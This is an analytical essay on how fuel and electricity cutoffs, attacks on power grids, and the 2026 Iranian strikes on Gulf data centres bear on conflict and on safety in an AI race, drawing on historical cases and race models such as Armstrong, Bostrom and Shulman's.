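Copeland counts 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991. Economic dependence played a moderate or strong part in 30 of them, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*. His book reports support for the theory in 86.7% of cases, which would be 26 of those 30.

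Fordham objects that nearly all these periods ended in a crisis or war, so the sample leaves out rivals who stayed at peace. If leaders had also been gloomy about trade in 200 other periods that stayed calm, only about one gloomy period in nine would have led to a crisis or war. Fordham also says the periods are defined inconsistently, since the book divides the Cold War into 11 cases but treats the Napoleonic Wars as one. Copeland's count is better evidence that worries about trade often accompany wars than that such worries usually cause them.

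### What separated war from restraint

The four cutoffs differed in several ways.

| | Japan, 1941 | Britain, 1956 | United States, 1973 | European Union, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 18–24 months of oil | Weeks of oil | Large domestic production | About three months of gas when stores are full |
| Other suppliers | None willing to sell enough | Only the United States | Many | Many, at a high price |
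| Already at war | Yes, in China | Yes, in Egypt | No | No, but arming Ukraine |
| Who withheld fuel | Its main rival | Arab states, then its main ally | Arab states | Its main rival |
| What they wanted | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | Withdrawal from Egypt | Less support for Israel | Less support for Ukraine |
| Result | War with the supplier | Britain gave way | No war, and the ban ended | No war with the supplier |

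Four cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered, but they rule out some simple explanations. The European Union did not fight Russia, so dependence on a rival isn't enough to cause war. Britain was short of oil and already fighting, but it withdrew. Only Japan was already at war, had no alternative supplier and faced a rival demanding that it give up its position as a great power.

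Smaller oil reserves do not necessarily make war more likely. Britain's reserves were too small for any military solution, so it had to settle quickly. Japan had enough oil to go to war but would have run short if it had waited, and reserves of that intermediate size may be the most dangerous.

### Which conditions hold for the compute race

China depends on a rival for advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, as Japan did for oil, and it cannot yet make enough good chips at home. By Kelanic's measures, China's shortfall is large and its supply is easy to interrupt. If the resource were oil, those conditions would make conquest a serious option. China has instead mostly chosen the least drastic response, building up its own industry. Conquest would also gain it less than seizing oil fields would, because captured fabs are hard to run.

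Two of the conditions from 1941 are missing. China isn't fighting a major war that consumes its chips, and Washington hasn't demanded that it give up territory to get them. A war over Taiwan could create both, because China would be fighting and the United States might offer to restore trade only if China withdrew.

The location of the fabs is also a concern. *Claimability in International Relations*, a study of oil discoveries, found that valuable resources lead to conflict only where territorial claims overlap. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Colgan's list suggests that the United States might also fight over the fabs, to stop China from dominating the chip market.

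An oil cutoff could still play a part in an AI-era war. *Desperate Measures* (2020) notes that some American strategists have proposed blocking China's oil at the Strait of Malacca if the two countries fought. Meierding thinks China might respond by seizing oilfields in central Asia or Siberia as a last resort. In both scenarios, the fight for oil results from a war already under way.

Chip controls could become a full embargo the way Roosevelt's freeze did, because they also work through export licences. Officials who refuse every application can turn a partial restriction into a complete one without a new decision by the president. American officials in 1941 were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, yet many still assumed that no sensible government would attack a much stronger country. Copeland warns that cutting China off economically could push it towards war over Taiwan, and he recommends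 keeping trade open as long as China avoids aggression.

Meierding adds that belief in resource wars could help cause them. Governments that expect others to grab supplies may hoard and restrict trade, which leaves their neighbours with fewer peaceful ways to get what they need. Chip controls and the race to build domestic fabs could have this effect even if nobody intends to fight over chips.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

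Chips keep working after the supply stops, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind without facing the deadline that Japan did. If two rivals start level and one gets no new chips while the other doubles its compute every seven months, the second has about six times as much after 18 months, the period Nagano gave the Japanese fleet, though the first can still run every model it could run at the start.

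Loss of compute also does less immediate harm to a military than loss of oil. Japan's ships would have stopped moving without oil, but an army that gets no new AI chips can fight much as it did before, unless its rival's extra compute quickly produces better weapons.

Chips are also less suited to stockpiling than oil. Oil stored for two years is nearly as useful as fresh oil, while a chip stored that long is well behind the newest models. A government expecting a chip embargo would therefore do better to buy chips early and use them immediately. It can also rent compute abroad and use it remotely, which no importer could do with oil, though the owner can cut off access at any time.

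Electricity for data centres resembles oil in that a country can be cut off from it. Backup fuel lasts only hours or days, so a country that lost power for its AI industry would feel the effects much sooner than Japan felt those of the 1941 oil embargo. The chips would be undamaged, however, and could restart when the power came back. A government that expected the power to return would have a reason to wait, which Japan's leaders thought they lacked.

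## What attacks on power grids and fuel supplies have achieved

Japan in 1941 and Europe in 2022 lost fuel because a supplier stopped selling it. A state can also destroy its rival's refineries, power plants and transmission lines. This can weaken the rival by leaving it less energy for fighting and manufacturing, coerce it into accepting a demand, or provoke it into retaliating. Several countries have lost most of their fuel or electricity and kept fighting, although advocates of such attacks have often assumed that weakening a country enough will coerce it.

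### German oil in 1944 and 1945

Germany had little crude oil. Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, but nearly all its aviation petrol came from 13 plants that made fuel from coal. The Allies began bombing these plants in May 1944. American investigators used captured German records to measure the results, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987) reprints their 1945 summary.

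Monthly output from the synthetic plants fell from 316,000 tons to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, a 95% drop. Aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany drew on its stocks to cover the shortfall, but they were almost gone within six months. The air force cut pilot training. The army began its December offensive without enough fuel to finish it, hoping to capture Allied supplies. Early in 1945, the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol. Two of the plants also made much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, so ammunition ran short too.

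Germany repaired the plants quickly, using up to 350,000 workers, and the bombers kept returning. The largest plant, Leuna, shows the pattern.

| Attacks on Leuna | Production restarted | Highest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | After about 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% |
| 20 July | 23 July | 35% |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28% |
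| Six heavy attacks, November and December | By January 1945 | 15% |

Over the whole year Leuna averaged 9% of its capacity. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks and more than 18,000 tons of bombs.

An earlier campaign failed because the Allies stopped too soon. In 1943 they bombed Schweinfurt, whose factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. The raids cut output there to 35% of its previous level, but the Allies lost so many aircraft that they did not return for four months. In that time Germany dispersed the industry, drew on its stocks and, where it could, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings. The Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

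The oil campaign weakened Germany badly, but its leaders fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. The investigators concluded that ordinary Germans would have voted to end the war much earlier, but in a police state they had no way to do so.

### Iraq's electricity in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft from the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's power system, mainly to paralyse the government. Before the war, Iraq had about 9,500 megawatts of generating capacity, roughly twice its peak demand (Griffith, 1994, *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*). TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, reports that less than 4% of that capacity was left by the end of the war. That would have met about 8% of peak demand.

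The leadership was less affected than the public. Griffith, a US Air Force officer whom the Iraqis shot down and captured, noticed that the intelligence service's headquarters in Baghdad still had working lights and a lift because the guards could run a generator.

When Iraq lost electricity in the 1991 Gulf War, water-treatment and sewage plants stopped, and access to drinking water fell by 75%. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), which drew on a survey of 9,034 households, warned that Iraq needed spare parts for its power and water systems as well as food and medicine. A later CESR fact sheet estimated that the war's effects on health killed 110,000 civilians, including 70,000 children under five. According to Global Policy Forum, a Harvard team had projected in 1991 that at least 170,000 young children would die within a year. These figures are uncertain and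 don't separate the effects of losing electricity from those of sanctions and other war damage, but even the lower ones are far above the number of civilians the bombs killed directly.

Iraq's troops withdrew from Kuwait only after weeks of air attacks on them and the start of a ground offensive, not when Iraq lost electricity.

### Why these attacks rarely coerce

Griffith examined American attacks on electricity in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and the decisions about whether to attack German and Japanese power in the Second World War. Planners hoped to break civilian morale, put pressure on leaders, hamper armies or slow weapons production. Griffith found that only slowing weapons production was a sound aim, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and gets no outside help. Attacks on electricity are a poor way to pressure leaders, who usually enter a war determined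 to win it, or to hamper armies, which have their own generators.

He also found that planners kept making the same mistakes. They knew how much electricity a country produced but little about who used it, and they expected the enemy to do nothing in response. In practice, governments ration power, draw on spare capacity or import what their factories can no longer make. North Vietnam spread portable generators around the country and kept receiving weapons from its allies.

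In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) studied all 40 strategic air campaigns between the First World War and 1991 and reached a similar conclusion about air power in general. He separated punishment, which hurts civilians or the economy, from denial, which convinces a government that its military plan will fail. Denial accounted for most of the successes. In *Hammer and Anvil*, he looked back at this work and wrote that punishment is "rarely, if ever, effective".

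Heavy American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 did not stop its support for guerrillas in the South. The bombing of 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet it helped bring North Vietnam to negotiate, because by then its army was attempting a conventional invasion that aircraft could stop. Pape identifies one possible success for bombing meant to punish a population, the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO's targets included Serbia's electricity supply. He thinks Serbia's leader gave way mainly because he feared a ground invasion.

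Critics in War on the Rocks found Pape's categories too mechanistic. This matters for energy because a blackout can stop an arms factory and a hospital at once. Still, the German and Iraqi cases fit his argument fairly well. Germany's loss of oil mattered most because it stopped tanks and aircraft, while Iraq's loss of electricity mostly hurt civilians.

Pape estimates that even successful denial usually takes nearly as long, and costs nearly as much, as fighting the war to the end.

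### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system since October 2022. Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of capacity that could run on demand, according to the IEA. By 2024 it had about a third of its pre-war capacity left, because Russia had occupied some plants and damaged or destroyed others. That summer, supply fell 2.3 gigawatts short of the 12-gigawatt peak demand. Repairs allowed Ukraine to become a net exporter of electricity again in the summer of 2025.

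Russian strikes undid much of this work the next winter, damaging more than 9 gigawatts of capacity after October 2025 (Kyrychenko 2026, *Ukraine restores a third of its power generation capacity*). In mid-January demand reached 18 gigawatts, but the system could supply only about 11. Parts of Kyiv had no electricity for 17 hours or more a day, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*.

Power plants take much longer to repair than to damage. In 2024 an executive at DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, told S&P Global that less damaged units might return within months, but others would need nine to twelve months or longer. DTEK had spent $110 million restoring ten units the winter before, and Russia had since hit several of them again. By early March 2026 Ukraine had partly recovered about 3.5 of the 9 gigawatts it had lost. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored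 nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out* gives a higher share.

Substations are a particular problem because they contain large transformers that few factories make, and a city can lose power when a substation fails even if the power stations still work. The IEA recommends that countries standardise this equipment and keep spares, since a missing transformer can keep everything connected to it offline.

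The attacks grew heavier in late 2026. Culverwell (2026) reported in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* that on 3 November Russia launched 289 drones and 76 missiles and stopped three of DTEK's thermal power plants. DTEK's chief executive, Maxim Timchenko, said many of the stations hit that autumn would be out of service until at least the following summer (EconoTimes 2026, *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer*). Some crews could not finish a repair before the next strike, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*.

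The campaign has weakened Ukraine. Factories lose working hours, the government spends scarce money on repairs and air defence, and people have begun to leave Kyiv. But the power system avoided collapse in the winter of 2025–26 (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from last winter*). Ukraine raised its electricity import capacity from 1.7 to 2.45 gigawatts and built 900 megawatts of small, scattered generators, which are harder to destroy than a large plant.

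Ukraine has not surrendered after four winters of attacks on its power grid. Ukrainians are much more willing to negotiate than they were in 2022, but military casualties and doubts about American support could explain that just as well as blackouts.

### Strikes on Russian refineries

Ukraine has retaliated mainly against Russian oil refineries. By one Reuters calculation, its strikes had shut down about 17% of Russia's refining capacity in August 2025. Russia restricted petrol exports to protect its own drivers, and reduced its loss of income by exporting some of the crude that its refineries could not process. By autumn 2026 the damage had contributed to a global diesel shortage.

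Russia has also begun to prepare for power plant failures. In December 2026 its energy minister called the grid stable while listing mobile generators and stocks of spare equipment, according to *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026). A draft decree from the ministry acknowledged that sabotage was affecting the output of electricity and heat.

Russia and Ukraine could now each hurt the other's energy supply, which gave both a reason to stop attacking it. In October 2026 President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire". Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, counted 76 Russian strikes on energy sites in the week that followed. Kyiv said it had held back at first and then resumed its own strikes. Countries already fighting a major war have less to lose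 from another strike than countries at peace, so this is only weak evidence that mutual vulnerability fails to restrain rivals in peacetime.

### Energy sites in the 2026 Gulf war

Retaliation was faster in the Gulf. In March 2026 Israel struck facilities at the South Pars field, Iran's largest source of gas. Within about a day Iran launched the strikes on Ras Laffan that will keep part of Qatar's LNG export capacity out of use for years. Qatar had not attacked South Pars, but it was within Iran's reach and its gas mattered to the United States' allies.

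The US threat to Iran's electricity is a better test of coercion. Later that month, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, then extended his deadline more than once. Iran responded by threatening energy and AI infrastructure in the Gulf. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, just before the last deadline expired.

The timing suggests that the threat had some effect on Iran, though its leaders had other reasons to want a pause after more than five weeks of bombing. The ceasefire did not achieve what Trump had demanded. Hilotin reports in *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* that an average of 95 commodity ships a day crossed the strait in February, but only about 10 a day after the closure. Traffic recovered to about 36 a day only after the June agreement, in which the United States also promised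 to lift its blockade. It fell to about 15 after fighting resumed in July.

Threatening the power plants may have helped to win a truce, but even a partial reopening of the strait required concessions from both sides. A threat can also work better than an attack, because the government still has power plants to protect.

### Cyberattacks and small groups

Cyberattacks on grids have so far done much less damage than missiles. In December 2015 hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The evidence from the 2015 attack pointed to Russia but did not prove its involvement, according to Discount PDH's *Cyber Attack on US Power Grid*. Operators restored power quickly because the hackers had switched equipment off but destroyed little of it.

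That record may understate the danger. The head of the US National Security Agency told Congress in 2014 that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American grid, and governments have reason to save their best methods for a crisis. But defences have improved, and the IEA credits Ukraine with preventing attacks that could have cut off power to millions of people.

A small group can black out part of a city without missiles or advanced hacking. On 3 January 2026, arsonists damaged high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households, home to roughly 100,000 people, lost power in freezing weather, as did more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*. It was the city's longest blackout since 1945. Engineers completed a temporary repair on 7 January.

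The far-left Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility for the arson attack on Berlin's grid in a 2,500-word pamphlet that the police considered genuine. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) reported that the group complained of the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies. AI was one of several grievances. The group also said that it was attacking the fossil fuel economy, according to DW (2026), and that it had chosen some of Berlin's wealthiest districts, according to Transformers Magazine's *Militants claim arson attack on Berlin grid*.

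The attack had no known effect on AI development. German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, and nobody treated the blackout as an act by a foreign state. In a tense AI race, a similar fire near a large data centre could cause more alarm before anyone claimed responsibility.

### Electricity attacks in an AI race

AI computing resembles the weapons production that Griffith thought worth attacking. It needs a large, constant supply of electricity, and a developer can't run a large site on emergency generators for months the way a government can run a bunker. Germany had six months of fuel stocks, while most data centres have backup fuel for hours or days. An attack that cut their electricity could therefore reduce computing very quickly.

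The share of compute lost would shrink over time if the developer could keep building elsewhere. Suppose a strike disables a fifth of one side's compute for nine months, about as long as a badly damaged Ukrainian power unit takes to repair. If that side's stock of chips keeps doubling every seven months and the new chips go to sites with power, the disabled chips make up 8% of the total by the end. To hold the loss at a fifth, an attacker would have to keep striking new sites, much as the Allies kept bombing Leuna, and by then the two countries would probably be at war.

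Coercion looks even less likely. A government that thought AI would decide its future would resemble the determined wartime governments in Griffith's and Pape's cases, few of which gave way when they lost electricity. Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could fairly argue that sabotage confined to an AI project is denial, the kind of pressure with the better record. If the sabotage hits a public grid, much of the harm falls on households, and the attack becomes more like punishment, which has nearly always failed.

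The attacker would also have to expect a similar attack in return. If the United States and China damaged each other's grids, the United States might recover more slowly, because it buys some of its transformers from China.

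## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran struck data centres as well as the energy sites around them. It was probably the first country to attack commercial data centres in a war. The confirmed damage in the Gulf states was to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, not clusters for training frontier AI models.

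### What Iran hit, and when

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. It has three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and three in Bahrain.

Objects hit the first UAE site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, according to the service notices that AWS (2026) posted for its customers. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) wrongly puts the first strike before dawn that day. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) wrongly dates the initial attack in Bahrain to 30 April, when AWS only posted an update about repairs. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) covered that update the same day.

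| Date in 2026 (local time) | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, about 4:30 pm | UAE | A drone hits the first AWS site and starts a fire |
| 2 March, about 9 am | Bahrain | An AWS site loses power after a drone lands nearby |
| 2 March, about 10 am | UAE | A second AWS site loses power after a direct hit |
| By 24 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
| Early April | AWS's Gulf sites | Another strike puts several zones out of action |
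| 21 July | Bahrain | Iran says it has fired cruise missiles at AWS |
| By early August | Iran | The United States attacks an Iranian data centre |

The evidence is strongest for the first three strikes, which AWS confirmed. Reuters reported the second disruption in Bahrain, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), but AWS did not announce it as a new event. Tom's Hardware reported the April strike. AWS's notices are consistent with that report, because the company described the third UAE zone as working normally on 2 March but by September listed all three as affected.

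Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who carried out the July attack, said they had destroyed the Bahrain site. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) noted that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed this. Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for months. CNN later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage, though the earlier strikes could have caused some of it. CNN described the American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's strikes, but the attack's date and effects are hard to establish.

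### Why the backups failed

The drones caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. At the first UAE site, the fire service switched off both the main supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire. The generators were therefore unable to keep the site running, as they would in a grid failure.

AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it did so for about 17 hours, until the second UAE zone lost power and the service began to fail. If each of three zones had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being down on any given day, two or more would be down together on about one day in 900 years. An attacker removes that protection by hitting several zones at once. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain also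 reached several zones and exceeded what the services could withstand.

Repairs took far longer than AWS expected. On 1 March it expected to restore power within hours. The next day it expected to need at least a day, and on 30 April several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). In mid-November AWS still marked nearly all of its UAE services as disrupted.

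AWS had been advising customers to move since the first days of the war. Most of its UAE customers restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Customers permanently lost any data stored only in Bahrain or the first UAE zone. The database company MongoDB warned its clients that data stored only in Bahrain could not be recovered.

### Iran's stated reasons

The Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir. Responsible Statecraft reports that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was one of only two non-American firms on the list. In April the Guards accused a longer list of American companies of supporting military operations against Iran and told their employees to leave their workplaces.

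Iran called the July strike retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which Iran was still building. It also justified the strike by saying that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence.

Amazon shares a $9 billion US military cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the military has used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and for identifying targets in Iran. But the contract doesn't show that these buildings did military work, and the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley quoted by CNN, pointed out that one data centre can hold both military and commercial data, and that the two can't be told apart from outside.

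Iran also had an economic motive. Its wider strategy was to respond to American air power by making the war expensive for the Gulf states and their partners, and AI was one of their most prominent investments. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran cited American support for the sector as a justification.

The strikes are weak evidence for the view that shifts in compute push rivals into conflict. Iran was already at war, had no leading AI developer and gained no computing power, so its attack does not resemble a preventive one by a state that fears losing an AI race. But competition between the United States and China helped make the Gulf sites targets. Washington required G42 and the Saudi company Humain to give up Chinese technology before they could buy advanced American chips. In Iran's eyes, this tied their data centres more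 closely to the United States, with which it was at war.

The strikes fit the view that shared dependence restrains states, but only as a case where that dependence was missing. Iran had little to lose when AWS went offline, because American sanctions already kept it from buying most American technology. It might have hesitated more to strike a Chinese company's data centre, since China buys most of Iran's oil, but no strike has tested this.

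### Insurance and new building

AWS waived all usage charges in the two regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to an Ars Technica story on macaw.me. Insurance did not cover the damage, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*. Commercial property policies usually exclude war damage.

By August, data-centre insurance was much more expensive, where companies could get it at all. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers weren't comfortable with certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering whether to build. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA compared data centres to giant warehouses full of costly equipment and thought owners could do little to harden them against bombs.

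The attacker's costs were much lower. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* explains that cheap drones let a country keep up pressure while saving better missiles for selected targets. Common estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. Even at the higher price, the charges AWS waived in March would pay for 3,000 drones.

The largest project at risk is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi designed to draw one gigawatt. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the site, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

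In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the government was quietly redesigning the campus. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection against air attack, and the other four gigawatts would probably be split among several sites around the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Days later, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease more than a year after announcing it would take a fifth of the campus.

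The project had not collapsed by the start of December. In late October, G42 still planned to build the full gigawatt and to start running the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A week later, Lee reported that OpenAI had signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi and that regional funds were discussing taking part in its next financing round (*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). The delay in signing a lease suggests that OpenAI is cautious about depending on the site, but it has not withdrawn.

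### Whether computing power was lost or moved

Operators lost the buildings and some of the machines, but most of the computing work moved elsewhere. AWS first suggested that its UAE customers restore their systems in Europe, then in the United States, Europe or Asia. Many of them stayed with AWS, so the American company kept much of the business despite losing the sites. The Gulf states lost out, having presented themselves as a safe place for other countries' computing.

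The amount was small for the industry. If $150 million was a normal month's charges for the two regions, they earned about $1.8 billion a year, roughly 1.5% of AWS's 2025 sales. Other regions could absorb that much demand with spare capacity, although customers who moved to the surviving UAE zones on the first day had to wait longer for machines.

The strikes partly support the view that energy shocks hardly matter to AI. Epoch AI had correctly rated Gulf data centres the most exposed of any region's, but it also expected the damage to AI overall to be limited. Amazon's high profits let it waive charges and replace equipment, but it could not recover the lost data or restart the buildings, however much it was willing to pay for electricity.

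Moving AI computing would be harder than moving a bank's software, because a company that loses a cluster of AI chips must buy replacements from the same limited supply as everyone else. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could run about 220,000 H100 chips, around 1.5% of the chips in Epoch's sales data. The full five gigawatts could run 5.6 million, more than a third, and more still with newer chips. Iran's threat to the campus would therefore matter much more in a few years than it did in 2026.

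If fear of attack stops companies from building in the Gulf, the effect depends on whether they are short of chips or electricity. If only chips are scarce, those meant for Abu Dhabi can go to Texas, which leaves the world's total compute unchanged and puts more of it in the United States. But the Gulf also offered electricity, and if the chips have to wait for an American grid connection, the American side loses their compute in the meantime. China's compute is unaffected in both cases, so the strikes could slightly improve its relative position and are unlikely to worsen it.

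In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute rejected the proposal to move AI work out of the Gulf to safer places. He had argued in May that Iran's strikes failed to create the hesitation Iran intended. The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus and the unsigned lease suggest that the strikes caused some hesitation, though much less than Iran probably wanted.

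### A precedent for sabotage

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can point out that a state has now wrecked an American company's data centres and kept them offline for more than six months, using weapons that many countries could afford. Before 2026 it was easier to doubt that any government would do this. However, the drones flew only a short distance from Iran to the UAE and Bahrain, and most frontier clusters are in the United States, far beyond their range.

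The strikes also fit David Abecassis's point that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. AWS customers with backups abroad could restart. A developer with a saved copy of its model would lose mainly computing time, and more of it if it had no spare chips elsewhere.

Iran's attacks did not coerce its enemies. The United States kept fighting and struck an Iranian data centre in return, and in July Iran answered an attack on a power plant by attacking a data centre. Both governments treated computing sites as another target for retaliation, which could draw AI companies into wars unrelated to AI.

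Even in open war, the cause of an outage was not obvious at first. AWS initially described the damage to each site as a "localized power issue". About five hours after its first notice, it mentioned that objects had hit the first UAE site, and it took about a day and a half to say publicly that drones were responsible. AWS may have known sooner, but a foreign government relying only on the public notices during a tense AI race would at first have seen what looked like an ordinary power fault.

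Under MAIM, states would also have to leave their AI projects exposed. After its first experience of attacks on data centres, the UAE was reportedly planning to spread most of its largest AI project across the country, which would make the project harder to disable.

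## Whether shortage leads to rushed deployment

After the Gulf strikes, most AWS customers could restart in another region. A frontier developer that loses scarce chips or power may not find a replacement, and it could try to catch up by spending less time and compute on safety. Rushed deployment means training or releasing a model with less testing and fewer safeguards than its developer would choose without a rival. No study has linked an energy shock to a developer's decision about safety. The reasons to expect a link come from race models, one experiment, and episodes that only partly resemble an energy shock.

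### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

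A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader sets its safety at 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win by setting its own safety just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of almost 0.2, compared with 0.12 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.5, the follower can win only with safety below 0.1, and its expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.1, so it has no reason to lower its safety.

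An energy shortage can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether it hits the leader or the follower. If a shock to the leader halves the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the shock instead hits the follower and widens the lead to 0.6, the leader's safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

A halt in Taiwan's chip production would narrow the American lead. In the earlier example, it left American companies with 2.5 times as much compute as Chinese ones instead of four times. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, the American lead in capability shrinks by about a third, and so does the leader's safety.

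A larger shock isn't always more dangerous. In this model, safety reaches zero when the shock brings the two teams level. If the leader lost 0.8 of capability, the former follower would lead by 0.4, and safety would return to 0.5.

Safety depends on hostility as well as capability. If a government blamed its rival for a blackout and enmity rose to 1, a lead of 0.4 would support a safety level of only 0.4, even if neither side lost any compute in the blackout.

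### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level of c ÷ (1 + e), where c is its own capability and e is the enmity between the teams. The table compares the two cases for a leader with capability 0.9, a follower with 0.5, and enmity of 0.8.

| Shock | Winner's safety if both know both capabilities | Winner's safety if each knows only its own |
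|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leader loses 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Leader loses 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Follower loses 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Secrecy softens the effect of a shock to the leader, because the follower doesn't learn that it has a better chance of winning. It also removes the benefit of a shock to the follower, because the leader doesn't learn that it has room to be more careful. Energy shocks are only partly secret, since outsiders can see a blackout but not how much training it stopped.

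In this model the more capable team always wins in equilibrium. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small lead turns into victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety barely improves a state's chances, so both sides stay careful, and a shock that narrows the lead should do little harm. The paper also finds that openness about capabilities makes a race safer than secrecy does, except when decisiveness is high. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but neglect safety when they learn they are close.

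Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of a government acting on a wrong guess about its rival. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. A government whose data centres had lost power could make a similar mistake, since it would know its own losses exactly but might underestimate its rival's.

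In other models, more of the danger comes from the follower. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile follower close behind the leader will gamble on a risky technology, and the danger falls if it catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile follower waits. An energy shock that pushed one of two level and very hostile rivals slightly behind would therefore make the race more dangerous in this model but safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly describes a leader whose strong position lets it pause and a follower tempted to cut corners.

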